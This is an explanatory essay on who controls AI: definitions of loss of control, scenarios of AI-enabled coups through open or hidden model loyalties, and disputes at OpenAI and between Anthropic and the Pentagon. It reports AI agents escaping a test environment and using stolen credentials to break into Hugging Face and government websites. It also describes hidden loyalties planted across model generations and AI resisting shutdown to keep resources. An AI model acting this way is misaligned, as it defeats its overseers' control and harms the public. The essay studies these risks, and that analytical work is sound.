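# Who controls AI: its developers, the wider economic and technological system, or no one

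## What does it mean to control AI, and who could lose that control?

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to machine-based systems that do tasks that normally require human intelligence. The founders of computing, including Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, already worried about whether people could keep control of such machines. In 2014, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell briefly stated this worry in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, an article in The Independent prompted by a Hollywood film then in cinemas.

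In the near term, they warned of weapons that choose and kill their own targets. Militaries were already considering such weapons, and Human Rights Watch and the United Nations wanted a treaty to ban them. In the medium term, they expected AI to bring great wealth and great dislocation, a forecast they took from Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee's book *The Second Machine Age*. They saw no physical law that would prevent machines from eventually computing better than human brains do. Such machines might repeatedly improve their own design, as the mathematician Irving Good had argued in 1965, and might outwit financial markets, manipulate human leaders and develop weapons that people could not understand.

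The four authors then wrote that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it, whereas "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all." The first question is about people and could also be asked of oil or printing presses, while the second is about the machines. Whether the two questions will arise in that order is open to dispute. The authors also leave out the possibility that every machine does what its owner tells it to do and the outcome is still one that nobody chose.

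That possibility had appeared in print fourteen years earlier in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), a Wired magazine essay about the dangers of new technology by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. The essay quotes a passage that describes two possible outcomes if machines can do everything better than people. In the first, people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines' decisions turn out better. Eventually the decisions that keep society running become too complex for humans to make, and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide", even though nobody has handed over power and no machine has seized it. In the second, humans keep control of the machines, but that control belongs to a tiny elite who no longer need anyone else's work and can treat the rest of humanity as they please.

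Joy had found the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and did not learn until the next page that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but still saw "some merit" in the reasoning. In the passage, Kaczynski worried about an elite holding too much power, whereas Joy mainly feared that power would spread to too many people. He thought robots, engineered organisms and nanomachines might copy themselves, and so put mass destruction within reach of individuals who had little more than the necessary knowledge.

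### What it takes to be in control

People on every side of this debate talk about "control", but few define it. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called loss of control "poorly defined to date". Taken literally, the term already covers a chatbot that gets around one of its guardrails.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint and define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and then attain them reliably. They exclude goals that will come true whatever anyone does, such as the sun rising, and goals achieved by luck, such as winning the lottery. Which goals are plausible depends on circumstances. Travelling to the moon was not a plausible goal for most of history, but it had become one by the middle of the twentieth century. The holder of control may be a person, a company, a state, or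 a loose group such as a research community.

On this account, being in control has four requirements, and Chin and colleagues' running example of a delivery company illustrates all four.

The company must be able to change its goals as well as set them. Suppose it has promised to deliver a truckload of parcels in the morning, but bad weather closes the road. It can send the parcels another way, deliver them late or cancel the delivery. Each of these is a new goal that serves an older one, staying in business. If the company could only repeat its original plan, the closed road would make it lose control.

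Control also needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting. Dispatchers find out where the trucks are and what the roads are like, choose routes, send instructions, and then check the results. Much of the acting is indirect, since the company sets schedules and pays bonuses but leaves the driving to the drivers.

Then it needs enough capacity to meet whatever disturbances occur. Chin and colleagues take this from the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby's "law of requisite variety" (1956), which is roughly that a system must have a range of responses to match the range of things that can upset it. A company with a spare truck can cope with a breakdown, but an earthquake that puts most of its drivers out of action ends its control over delivery times, however clever the dispatchers are. The capacity must also be usable, since a spare truck is no help if company rules forbid anyone to take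 it out.

Finally, the parts must be aligned, meaning that when one part pursues its own goals, it helps the whole reach its goals, at least where the two interact. A driver's evening guitar practice doesn't affect the company, but he is misaligned if he takes the truck across the state line and sells the load. Subtler cases matter more for AI. For example, if the company pays a bonus for every barcode scanned at the right address, a driver can scan the codes, collect the bonus and keep the parcels, while headquarters sees excellent delivery figures.

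There is a tradeoff between capacity and alignment. Drivers with wide discretion can cope with more surprises, but they also have more ways to go wrong. Strict rules reduce both. No level of discretion removes this tradeoff, which Chin and colleagues also find in law and in management generally.

The thieving driver also shows why it makes little sense to ask whether "things" are under control. He, not the company, controls the truck, but the company may still send a second truck, compensate the customer and keep its larger business intact. Chin and colleagues therefore argue that any claim about control must specify who has it and at what level of goals.

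Their definition is so broad that people lose control whenever they miss a train, which Chin and colleagues accept. A more serious difficulty arises for humanity as a whole, because no central body sets its goals. Chin and colleagues concede that these goals emerge from billions of people and countless institutions acting on one another, but argue that the loop can still work. They cite the ozone layer: scientists detected the thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer began to recover. But it is doubtful whether a goal that merely emerges has been "set" in the sense the definition requires. Some critics say that people never had control and so cannot lose it. Others hold that nobody can command a social system from outside, only disturb it. Chin and colleagues answer that someone who disturbs a system in ways that reliably bring about the desired result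 has control, imperfect but real. That is a good answer for a company or a government, but for humanity as a whole its force depends on how often such steering has succeeded.

### Controlling a machine and controlling what happens

Most writing on AI uses "control" in a narrower sense, to mean control over the machine. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on general-purpose AI for policymakers, defines control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes halting it. It defines a loss of control scenario as one in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.

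In this narrower sense, control most obviously belongs to the frontier developer, a company or state project that builds the most capable AI models of its time. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) explicitly takes the developer's point of view and treats control as having failed when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system. It also describes a tradeoff that every developer faces. A system that takes orders literally is dangerous because people rarely say exactly what they mean, while one that works out what its users probably meant is safer in that respect but harder to predict, and so harder to control.

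Alignment is the degree to which an AI system, or an institution, produces what the people it serves want. It differs from control. A system that robustly pursues its developer's intentions will remain under the developer's control, as Uuk and colleagues point out, but a developer might also keep control of a badly aligned system with sufficient safety measures. Researchers dispute whether any measures would be sufficient for a highly capable system. The developer's control can also limit the user's, as when a chatbot refuses a user's request because of how the developer trained it.

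The gap between controlling a tool and controlling the outcome is wider in society than in a single machine. Chin and colleagues mention two Amazon booksellers who each used an automatic system to set prices. The two systems reacted to each other until the price of one book passed 23 million dollars and nobody could sell it. Each program followed its seller's rule, yet both sellers lost control of the price, and no one else gained it. The programs were simple and only one book was at stake, but the case clearly separates the two kinds of control.

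Control can vanish in this way because, on Chin and colleagues' account, it is an ability that depends on several things, not a fixed stock that passes from hand to hand. An event can remove one of the things it depends on without giving the ability to anyone else. For example, AI makes it easy to fabricate evidence, while checking evidence still takes a lot of work, so a flood of fakes could exceed a court's capacity to find out what happened. An individual forger may win a case, but forgers do not acquire the power to run a justice system, so there is less of that power than before.

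Dependence on the same few providers can do similar damage. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, supplied 88% of the large language model access that businesses bought in 2025. A fault at one of them could stop work at many firms on the same day, and the provider would gain nothing from it.

People may also keep control of what they care about without directing every AI system that affects it, much as a shepherd with a dog can move a flock without commanding each sheep. Chin and colleagues therefore do not make direct control over AI a condition of human control. Direct control may be very useful, and it may prove indispensable with sufficiently capable systems, but that requires a separate argument.

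### Where lost control can go

When most people in a society lose control, that control can pass to a small group of people, to AI systems, or to no one.

The small group might be a company, a government, or a faction inside either one, and its AI systems do what it intends. Chin and colleagues describe a government that uses AI to restrict what its citizens can say and do, gaining control as they lose it. This would not count as loss of control under the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because someone always controls the AI systems. An assessment that used this definition could find no problem in a country whose citizens had lost nearly all say over their lives.

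An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone may download and run, because its developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Publishing them makes it harder for a small group to keep the technology to itself. But the developer cannot recall the copies, which brings back Joy's worry about the technology being in too many hands.

AI systems could instead gain control, which is the danger behind the long-term half of the 2014 sentence. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) attributes to Aguirre the term "control inversion", meaning that the AI comes to control the people who were supposed to control it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this active loss of control and says it would require systems with capabilities that let them undermine oversight, a propensity to use those capabilities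 that way, and a deployment that gave them the opportunity. Uuk and colleagues give the usual argument that resources, continued operation and freedom from interference are useful for almost any objective, so a sufficiently goal-directed system will tend to seek all of them. This argument does not assume that machines crave power or are conscious. Chin and colleagues are willing to treat an AI system as something that sets goals if its behaviour is goal-directed enough.

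Control may also go to no one, as the booksellers show on a small scale. On a large scale, this could happen in the economic and technological system, meaning the markets, firms, states and research communities whose joint course no single member decides. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for decisions so widely that human control erodes. The slow form of this, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them there, is called gradual disempowerment.

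Older work on AI safety mostly assumed that people either keep control of a very capable system or lose it. Later writers, as *Signals in the Noise* recounts, treat loss of control as a matter of degree. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, sorts cases by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. "Deviation" is limited harm that people can end, "bounded" loss of control is severe but can still be contained, and "strict" loss of control is severe and permanent. Apollo had AI systems in mind, but the same two criteria can apply to a junta or a runaway market.

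The line between the last two destinations is less sharp than it looks. In Kaczynski's passage, people drift into dependence without any machine seeking power, yet he concludes that the machines would be in effective control. By Chin and colleagues' definition, that follows only if the machines set goals of their own. If each machine merely carries out the instructions of a bank, ministry or retailer, and none of these institutions could stop without serious harm to itself, then neither the machines nor their owners are in control. A ruling clique, or an AI system that had taken over, could still set a goal for the whole society and reach it. If society had instead drifted into dependence, nobody could do that, and there would be no ruler to overthrow.

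## Could a small group use AI to take power over everyone else?

Small groups have often seized countries by force. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) cites a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. But all of those groups needed other people to carry the guns during the coup and to run the ministries and power stations afterwards.

Davidson and colleagues, in a report for the research organisation Forethought, argue that advanced AI could make it possible to seize power without the help of many willing people. In such an AI-enabled coup, AI does the work those people would once have done. They think one person might be enough, even in an established democracy. The result would be an extreme concentration of power, meaning that a small group can decide for others without effective checks.

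### Why rulers have needed other people

A coup depends less on firepower than one might expect. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson bases his account of coups on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers do not want to kill soldiers from their own country, and they want to end up on the winning side, so each does what he expects the others to do. A government that the whole army dislikes can survive as long as each soldier expects the rest to defend it.

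The plotters have to change that expectation. They capture a radio station, announce, without exaggerating too much, that the army supports them, and occupy a few important buildings. Or they gather the generals, declare that everyone present has already agreed, and wait to see whether anyone objects. If nobody does, the plotters have done most of what a coup requires.

Very small forces have toppled governments. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. But the plotters also needed the rest of the army not to intervene, and afterwards they needed a functioning country. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it gave way to a more democratic one.

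Military coups are rare in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. The greater danger there is an "executive coup", in which an elected leader fills the courts and the legislature with supporters and removes one check after another. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy for decades that most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. An executive coup also requires many helpers, who want a cause they can believe in and sometimes refuse. In the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, the US attorney general resigned rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate, and his deputy also refused. The third official obeyed, so this check is far from perfect, but the refusals did Nixon serious political damage.

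AI could do the work that a small group would otherwise need other people to do, without refusing as people might. The argument concerns systems far more capable than those of April 2025, when the report appeared. They would beat top human experts at weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and would control robots good enough to replace soldiers and manual workers.

There would also be many of them. Davidson and colleagues start from an estimate that the largest AI company will have enough chips by 2030 for about 10²³ operations per second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI did as much with each operation as a brain does, the company could run between one million and ten billion copies. Each could work all 8,760 hours of the year, against about 1,800 for an American worker, so together they would do the work of between 5 million and 50 billion people.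 The world has about 20 million full-time researchers, so the low figure is a quarter of that and the high one is 2,500 times as many. The true number is very uncertain, though Davidson and colleagues think the upper end is more plausible. Even the low figure would be plenty for a coup, and whom the copies obey matters more than how many there are.

### Open loyalty, hidden loyalty and exclusive access

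Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors. Two of them concern "loyalty", which here refers to how a system behaves rather than what it feels.

The simplest way to take power with AI is through an AI workforce that openly obeys one leader, an arrangement called singular loyalty. It could come about without any plot. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so a demand that military robots follow his orders sounds reasonable. Existing military AI systems follow instructions, and human operators are responsible for staying within the law. If that practice continued after robots had replaced the operators, nobody would be left to refuse an illegal order. The alternative is to build robots that judge whether an order is legal, but people may not trust them to do so. It is also hard to specify what such a robot should do when a president and a court disagree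 about the law.

A crisis would make matters worse. In one of the report's examples, an army rushes robots into service because of tension with a rival power. The robots' makers have trained them to follow both the law and the head of state, but never decided which takes priority. Davidson told AXRP that a robot army answering only to the president would clearly go against the intention of the US Constitution, but that he could not be confident the literal text rules it out.

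Hidden loyalty is harder to achieve. Like a human spy, a secretly loyal system would appear to serve its institution while working for someone else. It would have to pursue its real master's interests flexibly, in situations nobody had planned for, whereas a back door only triggers a fixed behaviour when a rare input arrives. Researchers have trained models to conceal their goals, but Davidson and colleagues judged in 2025 that such deception was basic and easy to discover. The training also took so much technical work that someone in the company would probably have noticed.

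Davidson and colleagues expect automation to remove that obstacle. Once AI systems do the research at an AI company, its chief executive could order them to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, and no human employee would need to know. Those models could then build the same loyalty into their successors. Outside auditors might miss it if their own AI tools were weaker than the company's, or if the company withheld its training data. They concede that detection methods will improve too, so the attempt could fail.

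The remaining risk factor is exclusive access, where a few people have much better AI than everyone else. By April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a demanding test of scientific knowledge. The cost of developing a frontier model was multiplying by about 2.5 each year, and a government might merge the remaining projects for security. Access could also narrow inside a project. Companies will probably keep their most dangerous capabilities from the public and many of their own staff, but a chief executive can demand an exemption. Once AI has replaced the human researchers, hardly anyone else will need access for their work.

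### Who could do it, and how

A head of state already has legal authority and can carry out most of a power grab in public. He can have AI systems loyal to him installed in the ministries and the army, defend each step as legitimate, and dismiss officials who object. Governments also have many legal powers that they seldom use because they lack the staff. Cheap AI labour would let a leader use these powers fully, for example by watching opponents more closely and taking more of them to court. By the time the leader ignores a court ruling or sends drones to clear a protest, nobody may be able to stop him.

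A company leader, by contrast, has the best AI from the start but no claim on the army. American companies have been involved in coups in poor countries, as the fruit companies were in the original "banana republics". But Davidson told AXRP that he knew of no arms manufacturer that had used its own weapons to seize power. He suggests this is because weapons need soldiers, whom the state trains, and because states buy from several suppliers, who would all have to conspire. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and if one company's AI designed most of the weapons, the suppliers would not need to conspire. The company leader would still have to plant hidden loyalties in the systems he sold, hack into systems already in service, or build a force of his own.

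Officers planning a coup already have troops, but they need to persuade the rest of the army. In another of the report's scenarios, most military personnel have come to rely on the same AI adviser. A handful of officers with access to the most advanced hacking tools break into it and use it to tell everyone that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Plotters in past coups seized radio stations for the same purpose, but the adviser reaches each soldier separately and already has his trust.

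None of these people would need to control every machine. Davidson thinks a coup could succeed with the support of a tenth of the military's AI systems, if the others did nothing during a constitutional crisis. The historical coups make this plausible, but the comparison is weaker than it looks because human soldiers stay in barracks out of fear and uncertainty about what their comrades will do. Whether a machine stood aside would depend on how people had designed and trained it. If they had trained most military systems to resist an illegal seizure of power, we could learn little from the examples of Dahomey and Ghana.

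### One scenario from start to finish

The longest scenario that Davidson and colleagues describe begins in 2030, when the US government merges all frontier AI development into a single project to build a superintelligence for national security. The project's director receives very broad authority.

His team produces an AI system that can improve itself. He gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and soon he directly commands a large automated workforce. Nobody outside the project has anything as capable.

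The director then begins to fear what the Pentagon will do with his technology. He consults an AI adviser that only he can use, and it suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. His automated researchers carry this out, and each generation of systems passes the loyalty on to the next. Outside organisations run rigorous security tests but do not detect it, because the project is far ahead of anyone who could check its work. The armed forces buy drones, tanks and communication networks with the hidden loyalty built in.

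Nothing visible happens until the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power. The director then orders combat robots to surround the White House. The generals find that the robots no longer respond to them, and the director declares himself head of state, promising more rational government.

In this scenario, the three risk factors reinforce one another. Open loyalty inside the laboratory lets the director create hidden loyalty outside it, and exclusive access keeps anyone from noticing. The director does not set out to become a dictator, and Davidson and colleagues think a usurper would most plausibly start with more modest aims.

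The beginning and end of this scenario have precedents. Governments have put secret weapons research under one authority, and small armed forces have surrounded a seat of government while everyone else stood by. But no one has run a major research programme without human colleagues, kept a loyalty hidden through several generations of AI, or commanded an army without human soldiers. These middle steps are forecasts, and the scenario requires all of them to come true. Davidson and colleagues do not estimate the probability of the whole sequence or how many leaders would want to seize power.

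### How a small lead could become a large one

The director's advantage depends on AI speeding up AI research, a form of self-improvement that Irving Good foresaw in 1965. Davidson estimated a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI had fully taken over this research, software improvements alone would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. Davidson and colleagues compare that much progress to the difference between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

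Three years of progress in four months is nine times the usual speed. At that speed, a rival three months behind the leader is behind by what would normally be 27 months of progress. The gap in capability can therefore become very large even if the lead stays at three months.

This depends on several conditions. AI has to take over all of the research, since any part left to people would slow down the rest. Software has to keep improving very quickly without waiting for new chips. The rival must also not speed up at around the same time. If it automates its own research three months after the leader, it goes through the same acceleration three months later, and the leader has only a brief window. To keep its lead, the leader would have to use that window to buy more chips, lobby for restrictions on competitors or sabotage them, all of which Davidson and colleagues consider possible. Davidson's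 own estimate leaves a 60% chance that software progress will be slower than this scenario assumes.

A head of state may not need any such acceleration. If the army replaced its soldiers with AI systems over twenty years, and those systems obeyed only him, he could then take power without ever having had better AI than his opponents.

### Rivals are close behind

Evidence from 2026 counts against long periods of exclusive access. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared major open-weight models with publicly available closed models on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, meaning that a closed model had first reached its score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights were released on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. The best American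 open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, had earlier found average lags of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026 (*Open-weight models*).

The lag is longer in cybersecurity, which matters more for a coup than most other skills. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis by Barry at Epoch, compared GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with earlier closed models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, covered slightly older open models earlier that year and put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two groups used different tests, so Epoch's higher figure does not mean that the gap had started to widen.

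Anthropic has also tried to restrict access. In the spring of 2026, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own. It gave the model only to selected partners, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 also had strong cyberattack abilities. In simulated tests, attackers using simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but Barry also ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for cyber capabilities.

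Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, had already concluded in June that nobody could keep such capabilities in trustworthy hands any longer. This makes it harder to defend a hospital's computers, but it also means that a would-be dictator's opponents will soon have similar tools. GLM-5.3 can help people secure systems as well as attack them.

Davidson and colleagues anticipated some of this when they wrote that less well-resourced groups could often match a frontier model one or two years later, because the computing power needed for a given level of performance was falling about threefold a year. The lags in 2026 are much shorter, but a developer like Amazon has far more resources than the groups they described.

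They reply that a three-month lead is small only while progress is slow. They also argue that public releases do not show the true frontier, because companies use their models internally for months before release. Raschka likewise notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Finally, a group that downloads an equally good model but has the chips to run only a few copies will not be able to compete with a company that can run millions. Computing power also affects how well a single model performs. OpenAI's o1 model scored about 20% on a mathematics competition when it used little computing power per question and about 80% when it used a lot.

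Their most important reply, which Davidson makes in the AXRP interview, is that if a state's robots run software that obeys the president, his opponents gain little from having equally good software, because they cannot install it on the robots. Close rivals do protect against a company that wants to keep its capabilities to itself, and they make hidden loyalties easier to find, since capable outsiders can check the systems. They offer much less protection against a head of state who already commands the robots.

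### Armies take time to build

Raising a military force today takes many people and a long time, and someone would notice a private army well before it could threaten a state. Davidson and colleagues accept that this is true now, but they argue that AI from a single project could do more military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade, and that robots could then make the weapons without human workers who might reveal the plan. They also cite a rough estimate by Benjamin Todd that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below one dollar.

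A small group could build an army without calling it one. A head of state could misuse procurement rules to equip a personal guard. A company could grow rich, build factories and general-purpose robots for ordinary business, and switch them to military use only when the government tried to break it up. Competition lawsuits often take years, which might be too slow to stop it. Davidson and colleagues point out that Britain's industrial lead once gave it military power around the world. But thousands of firms shared that industry and thousands of people worked its machines, so no single owner could turn it against the country.

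This is the most speculative part of their case. Research can speed up a design, but factories still need land, power, metal and permits, and a building site is hard to hide. Davidson and colleagues consider it less plausible that a chief executive would set out to build an army in secret. Davidson says in the AXRP interview that a coup relying on exclusive access and a few automated factories would work only if the more science-fictional claims about superintelligence were true.

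Taking over a force that the state has already built is easier than building one. How soon a group could do this depends mainly on how fast armies replace soldiers with machines. Davidson and colleagues expect military competition to push armies to make this change, even against their better judgement, but governments could choose otherwise.

### Institutions fight back

Davidson has serious doubts about the company route. If a company planted a hidden loyalty in a model, someone might expose it five years later by running a newly invented, better test on a stored copy. The training data might also reveal it. He told AXRP that armies would use hundreds of specialised AI systems to control hundreds of kinds of equipment, and that contractors and military reviewers, already on the watch for foreign spies, would inspect the designs. Secretly controlling all these systems might be impossible.

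The interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested a further deterrent. An executive who has trained an AI system to hide its loyalties knows that such systems can do this, and so has reason to worry that it is also hiding goals of its own. Davidson was only partly convinced, because he expects companies to be able to plant hidden loyalties well before AI systems could develop and conceal their own goals unaided. He thinks a planned research effort can achieve much more than a single system improvising. But he granted that an executive plotting to take power would need to spread his systems through the army faster than his rivals did, and would hesitate to do so if he feared misaligned AI.

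The doubts about secrecy apply much less to heads of state, who can openly demand AI that is loyal to them and present each step as lawful. Courts, legislatures and the press can resist, and in mature democracies they have usually succeeded. They failed in Venezuela and Hungary, even though the leaders there still needed human supporters. Davidson and colleagues believe that safeguards could make the risk very low if work on them began early. But they also describe a scenario whose events have each happened before over other issues: a popular president pushes loyal AI through the executive branch despite public outcry and resignations, and judges under pressure allow it.

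Davidson thinks the danger is greatest where few checks on power remain. He told AXRP that China and Russia face a very large risk of an executive coup because their leaders have already taken at least half of the steps toward one. AI might entrench whoever is in power there by replacing the generals and officials who could otherwise remove them.

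## Who can overrule a leading AI company today?

A company leader who wanted to use AI to take power would have to get past many people before an army became involved. Between 2023 and 2026, directors, employees, governments and voters all tried to overrule leading AI developers. Some succeeded, but rarely on matters that determine how a company builds its models.

### Directors and employees

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with the directors. The board had the legal right to do this because it governed the nonprofit that controlled the business, and investors had no vote. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

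The OpenAI board's decision to remove Sam Altman lasted five days. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept unless the board resigned. Many of them also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board, though he agreed to an investigation and to stay off the new board at first. The directors had the authority to remove him, but they could not enforce their decision because nearly all of the company's employees could have moved to Microsoft.

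Employees have much less power when only a few of them object. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated at OpenAI's request and published a detailed report in late August. In early October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

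OpenAI fired three safety researchers and accused them of mishandling sensitive information outside company procedures, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026), a digest of the early coverage. The company later called this a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives the researchers' very different account. Korbak said that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the three said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

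OpenAI has not revealed what information was involved, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Either way, the company alone decided how much its staff could tell an outside evaluator. The researchers could only publish a letter urging OpenAI to keep its promise to let independent safety monitors work inside the company.

Months before the Hugging Face break-in, employees warned management that nobody was adequately monitoring new models during testing, according to a New York Times report cited in Görgen (2026), *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*. Management told them that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule.

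### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is a customer with far more ways to apply pressure. In March 2025 it began using a version of Anthropic's model Claude made for national security work, and that July it signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounted this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) and found that these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

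In the autumn of 2025 the department demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its contractors and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing supplies the nation needs, to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats contradict each other, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential to national security.

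Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth declared that no military contractor could do business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed within a week. Anthropic challenged it in two courts because the department had relied on two laws.

In California, Judge Lin blocked the measures in the spring and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and that Hegseth had no authority to order contractors to boycott the company. She also ruled that the department was free to choose another supplier.

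Anthropic lost the other case on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under a broader law from 2018. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, read the law to cover anyone who might manipulate a product so that it stopped doing something the department needed, whatever their motives. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

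The judges also emphasised different facts about a developer's control over a model it has delivered. Judge Lin stressed that Anthropic cannot change a delivered model or shut it down, and that the department tests each new version before using it. The Washington majority stressed that Anthropic trains those new versions, and that the department cannot keep using old ones forever. Both points are correct, because a developer has almost no day-to-day control over a model running on a customer's machines but gains a good deal over several years as the customer moves to new versions.

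The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case, argues that a company cannot become embedded in military systems and also keep a private veto over lawful operations. It says officials accountable to the public should decide how the country fights. This is a strong argument against letting Anthropic approve individual operations, but Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say beyond its usage policy. Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The department could have stopped buying Claude without trying to stop thousands of other firms from buying it.

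The department has since replaced Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the migration was nearly complete. On 5 October, the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products and had turned to OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to the Korean news story *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). The change took longer than planned because so many systems used Claude, including Maven, the data company Palantir's platform for sorting and analysing intelligence.

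On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, with the request still pending, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would grant it. The full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

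Neither side made the other give in. Anthropic never signed the clause, and the Pentagon no longer has to work under Anthropic's limits. The Pentagon could accept this outcome because it had other suppliers, who, Hegseth said, had never raised such concerns. The government was more accommodating where Anthropic had no equal. In April 2026, while the dispute was in the courts, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and the National Security Agency reportedly began to use it.

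### A promise made at the White House

On 29 September 2026, four days after the Washington ruling, Amodei and other AI executives had lunch with President Trump at the White House. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

Incidents at OpenAI had made it harder to leave the companies alone. Besides breaking into Hugging Face, its agents had got into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, and accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market. OpenAI had not noticed the intrusions at the two US agencies. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found them.

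The signatories agreed to put internal controls on the training of their models, appoint a team to prevent unintended intrusions, and hire an outside auditor who would report to an independent committee. But according to Görgen, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained that this committee is each company's own board of directors. No public authority receives the reports or can punish a company for ignoring them. House Speaker Mike Johnson mentioned "consequences" for companies that broke the agreement but did not specify any. Trump floated a ten-person oversight committee without defining its members or powers.

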